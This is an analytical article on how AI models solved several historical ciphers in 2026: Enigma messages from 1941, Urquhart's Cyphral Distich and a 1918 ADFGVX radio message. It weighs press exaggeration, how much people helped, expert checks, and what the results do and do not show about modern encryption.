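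GPT-6 Astra found the key to one Enigma message. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski first broke the cipher itself in 1932, as IT之家 mentions in its report, but Life.ru's headline says that AI took ten hours to break the German Enigma cipher, "which had remained a secret for 85 years".

The figure of 85 years is also misleading, because it suggests that codebreakers had been trying to break the message since 1941. Probably nobody had tried before 2005. Its content was also not much of a secret by 2026. From 2017, anyone who had the deciphered text of message 173 could read Waschbusch's question about the route in almost the same words.

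IT之家 and Pixel Magazine both give the figure as 83 years in their headlines. That would date the message to 1943, but IT之家's article dates it to 10 July 1941.

The headline of Kurfürst (2026), *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války*, exaggerates by describing cryptologists as in shock. Weierud, who wrote that he was "still in awe", and Schneier, who called the break "pretty amazing", were impressed rather than shocked. Kurfürst, who credits TechCrunch for the details, gives 2005 as the start of the failed attempts. Сизов's claim, in the title of another article, that the models passed the Turing test can only be a play on Turing's name, because nobody tested whether a person could tell the models from a human in conversation.

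The headlines also gave the model more credit as the days passed. On 17 September, IT之家's headline said that a developer had deciphered the message with the help of GPT-6 Astra. A day later, Life.ru's headline said that AI had deciphered it, though the article still said that the model had "helped". By 26 September, after Schneier had quoted Weierud's account to his readers, Tyson's headline described the AI as autonomous. None of these reports added evidence about what Leffen typed.

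## How the result compares with other AI work on ciphers

On 20 September 2026, five days after Leffen sent Weierud the key to message 172, Jack Willis, whom Begeek describes as a cryptanalyst, broke message 285 (FMNGI) of 31 July 1941, which is on the same list. He used Claude Opus 5, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Weierud announced this in his comment on Schneier's post and wrote that the first break had inspired the second.

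### A frequent signature

Willis's attack also used a crib, XHARTJENSTEINX. Weierud writes that the name Hartjenstein occurs very often as a signature. The same officer signed BOTKB, one of the short messages that Ostwald and Weierud discussed in 2017, so the clue had been public for years.

GPT-6 Astra could take its crib from an almost identical message. The list of unread messages doesn't mention a similar match for FMNGI, so the guess had to come from patterns in the traffic as a whole. This makes FMNGI the more encouraging result for anyone who hopes to read other messages this way.

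FMNGI is shorter than message 172. Weierud gives its length as 63 letters, but the list by Sullivan and colleagues shows that this includes the five-letter group at the start, leaving 58 letters of cipher text. The crib has 14 letters, as many as ROSENOWROSENOW, but it uses ten different letters instead of six, so it would normally give a Bombe fewer loops. But the crib is a signature, which usually comes at or near the end of a message, so there are few places to try it.

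The 44 letters outside the crib provide about 136 bits of evidence, while specifying the key takes 72 bits. The margin of 64 bits is about half that of message 172, but a wrong key would still be extremely unlikely to produce readable text. Weierud calls the break successful, but his comment gives neither the key nor the German text, so his readers can't repeat the check.

According to Begeek, Willis guided Claude much more than Leffen guided GPT-6 Astra. Kurfürst also writes that Claude got more hints. The two accounts are so similar that they may share a source, and neither gives an example of a hint. If Willis suggested the signature, the most important idea came from a person.

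Begeek reports that after these two breaks Weierud counted seven unread Enigma messages, plus one whose text is known but whose key is not. This fits the July list, where seven of the 14 entries remain after subtracting three that codebreakers have since read, three that may come from a different machine, and message 138, which is marked as the same as message 140. But the count covers only Weierud's collection. A reader of Schneier's post noted that the YouTube channel Veritasium had just challenged its viewers to decipher an unread naval Enigma message.

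No one seems to have announced another solution from the 1941 list by early December. Begeek wrote in September that the list looked much closer to being finished, given how quickly the two messages were solved. But two successes don't show how easy it is to guess the words of the other seven.

### A prayer hidden in a book

The Cyphral Distich is much older and simpler than the Enigma messages. It is two lines of 32 numbers at the end of *Logopandecteision* (1653), a book by the Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart. The journal *Notes and Queries* posed it as an open problem in 1899. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 solved it for Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. People who had tried earlier looked without success for a cipher alphabet, a table that turns numbers into letters.

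The key was the book itself. Urquhart placed 32 petitions, which he called Proquiritations, just before the cipher, and he emphasized the number 32. According to a poem beside the cipher, readers will find their own "heart's wishes" in it, and many of the petitions end with a wish. The model combined these clues to find the rule. The first number gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number gives the position of a word in the second petition, and so on. The reader takes the first letter of each of these words.

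The first line begins 5, 3, 27, 38. The fifth word of the first petition starts with O, the third word of the second with G, the 27th word of the third with O and the 38th word of the fourth with D. The whole line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and". The second line uses the same petitions and completes the rhyme with "Make him the supreme ruler of this land".

This can't be a coincidence. If Urquhart's English is about as predictable as the Army's German, 64 letters provide about 200 bits of evidence, and the rule leaves a solver almost nothing to adjust. Jaff mentions only one doubtful point, the Latin phrase *hinc inde*, which has to count as a single word.

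Jaff asked the model to solve an unsolved cipher, told it to think creatively and encouraged it to read about the mathematical problems that Fable had already solved. Jaff also told it to avoid ciphers that could have many plausible answers and steered it away from the hardest targets, such as the last part of the inscription on Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters.

The solution took 44 minutes, and Jaff didn't intervene. The article first says that Vals AI gave the model the Distich to solve, but later describes the model looking through several problems before it settled on this one. If the model chose the cipher, the 44 minutes may not include the time it spent choosing.

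The model then tried a longer cipher, the Cyphral Octastich, from Urquhart's book *The Jewel* (1652). It has 285 numbers, each of which counts words on a successive page instead of in a petition. The model recovered another prayer for the king, except for nine letters that came out as CONERTHTO. It reported that it had tested several explanations for these letters and none gave English.

The strongest outside opinion is from David Oranchak, who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-character cipher. He wrote in a 7 November comment on Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) that both solutions appear correct, and linked to a video that goes through the steps.

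The commenter kjfriedo had already compared part of the longer solution with scans of a Glasgow copy of *The Jewel*. The rule produced the same nine unreadable letters from the printed pages, so a faulty digital text doesn't explain them. These letters also support the solution, because a solver who adjusted the rule to get good English would have adjusted it there. By 10 September kjfriedo had not checked all 285 numbers.

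There is still some doubt about where the Distich comes from. Oranchak could trace it only to an edition of 1834, and the British Library's copy of the 1653 book doesn't contain it. If an editor added the cipher in 1834, the solution would still be correct, but Urquhart wouldn't be the author. In September, kjfriedo wrote in the same discussion on Schneier on Security that a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland does include the Distich, which may settle the question.

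### A cruiser at Sevastopol

GPT-6 Astra also deciphered a German radio message from the end of the First World War, according to Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026). A developer known as Prinz announced the solution on 17 September. The message came from a list of 50 unsolved ciphers, probably Klaus Schmeh's *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (ScienceBlogs, 2017), which also includes the Distich. The 46th entry in Schmeh's list covers about 20 German radio messages of 1918 in the ADFGVX cipher.

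ADFGVX is a hand cipher with two stages. A clerk first looked up each character in a six-by-six grid that held the 26 letters and the ten digits. The letters A, D, F, G, V and X labelled the rows and columns, so each character became a pair of these letters. The clerk then wrote the pairs in rows under a keyword and sent the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters. This separated the two letters of most pairs, which made the cipher hard to break.

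The keyword was TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG (troop movement). Analysts already knew it but thought it had come into use on 9 December 1918, after this message's date of 29 November. GPT-6 Astra tried it anyway. In a 2017 comment on ScienceBlogs, the codebreaker George Lasry had written that known keys would very probably fit most of these messages, and that errors in enciphering, sending or interception had kept them unread. Lasry had read similar messages by trial and error, but not the ones on Schmeh's list.

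GPT-6 Astra suggested that earlier attempts may have failed because the keyword had been given the wrong date. That is plausible if people had tried only the keys they believed were valid on the day. But each key lasted three days, so the list of known keys can't have been long, and a codebreaker could have tried them all. Errors in the message may therefore have contributed to the failures too.

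According to the text, an English cruiser had arrived at Sevastopol and an Allied squadron would follow on the 26th. At least two characters are wrong. EINLIEG should presumably be EINLIEF (put into port), and the date given for the cruiser reads S4STEN, where the S must be an error for a digit. Such errors are easy to explain, because one wrong letter in a pair gives another character in the same row or column of the grid.

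HMS Canterbury reached Sevastopol on 24 November 1918, which fits the damaged date, and Prinz found the squadron's arrival on the 26th in historical records. This is good evidence, since neither date could have come from the keyword. Oddly, a message sent on the 29th describes a squadron as following on the 26th, though the operator may have been sending old news.

The text is also long enough to rule out chance. Its 85 characters provide about 260 bits of evidence, while a solver free to choose any grid and any order of 19 columns would have only about 195 bits of freedom. But this holds only if the text comes from the intercepted letters, which someone other than Prinz should confirm. Tech Times UK doesn't quote an outside expert.

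Prinz writes that the message had never been deciphered "to my knowledge", and the caution is justified. *Deciphering ADFGVX messages from the Eastern Front of World War I* (Lasry, Niebel and colleagues, 2017) reports that British and American intelligence intercepted hundreds of ADFGVX messages in 1918 and recovered most of the keys, so someone may have read this one at the time.

### What opened each cipher

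| Cipher | What opened it | What the person did | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 172, 1941 | A place name from a nearly identical message | Set the goal; accounts differ on the rest | Weierud |
| Message 285 (FMNGI), 1941 | A frequent signature | Guided the model more closely | Weierud |
| Cyphral Distich, 1653 | The 32 petitions printed before it | Set the goal and ruled out some kinds of cipher | Oranchak and a pseudonymous commenter |
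| Radio message, 1918 | A known keyword, tried outside its supposed dates | Unclear from the press report | Prinz and the model, using naval records |

In all four cases the decisive clue came from outside the cipher text, and people could have used it years earlier. None of the solutions needed a new method of codebreaking. Jaff similarly calls the answer to the Distich simple in hindsight and credits the model with persistence rather than an extraordinary feat of cryptanalysis.

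Jaff's explanation is that such problems had lacked human attention. Few people will spend days reading an obscure book from 1653 on the chance that it contains a clue, but a model can do it for anyone who asks. This explains the Distich well but the Enigma messages less well, since capable people had worked on that collection for two decades, though they had mostly stopped guessing words.

These ciphers also suit a model that works without supervision because a right answer is easy to recognise. Trying many bad ideas does little harm as long as the model can tell when an idea works. The right answer to many historical puzzles is harder to recognise, which is why Jaff told Fable to avoid puzzles with several plausible answers.

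### The attempts nobody publishes

Nobody knows how many attempts were made, so four successes in about three weeks don't establish a high success rate. Jaff had spent months trying to get models to solve an important cipher, and no other leading model produced a solution that Jaff could verify. We know about those failures only because a success followed. Someone whose model works on an unread message for two days and finds nothing has little reason to publish the attempt.

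The choice of targets also makes the models look better. GPT-6 Astra picked the message it considered most promising, and Jaff thinks Fable's real achievement was to notice that the Distich was unusually easy to solve. That is a useful skill, but these results don't show how a model would do on a cipher that someone else had chosen.

Academic work has so far covered easier ciphers. In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on historical postcards, most of them in simple substitution ciphers. They separated reading the handwriting from deciphering the text, and showed that the AI could solve selected typical examples. Such examples can show what a model can do, but to measure how often it succeeds, researchers would need to fix a set of ciphers in advance and publish every result.

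### Encryption in use today

The Enigma breaks are poor evidence about the encryption that protects a phone or a bank account, mainly because a codebreaker can find the Enigma's key in parts. Both the Bombe and hill climbing exploit this great weakness. The number of keys matters less. The Enigma has 2⁷² keys, more than the 2⁵⁶ of the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977.

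Modern ciphers don't allow this kind of partial success. In the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its type, a key with one wrong bit gives output as useless as a key that is wrong throughout, so a hill-climbing program would get no sign that it was nearing the right key.

Designers also assume that the attacker has cribs. They consider a cipher sound only if an attacker with large amounts of matching plain text and cipher text, even text the attacker chose, still has no practical way to find the key. Against AES, a correct guess like ROSENOWROSENOW would help a program recognise the right key when it tried it, but would not narrow the search. A program testing a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key, the shortest that AES uses, compared with 130,000 years for the Enigma.

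These are design goals, and nobody has proved that AES meets them. Researchers are now using AI to look for weaknesses in modern cryptography, which is separate work from solving old messages. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* presented a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, and an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Neither attack affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard.

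Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported a more serious result in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

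*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are restricting access to the research. Outsiders therefore can't check these findings the way they can check the key to message 172. But the US National Security Agency took the findings seriously enough that on 2 December it advised an immediate move to the new standards.
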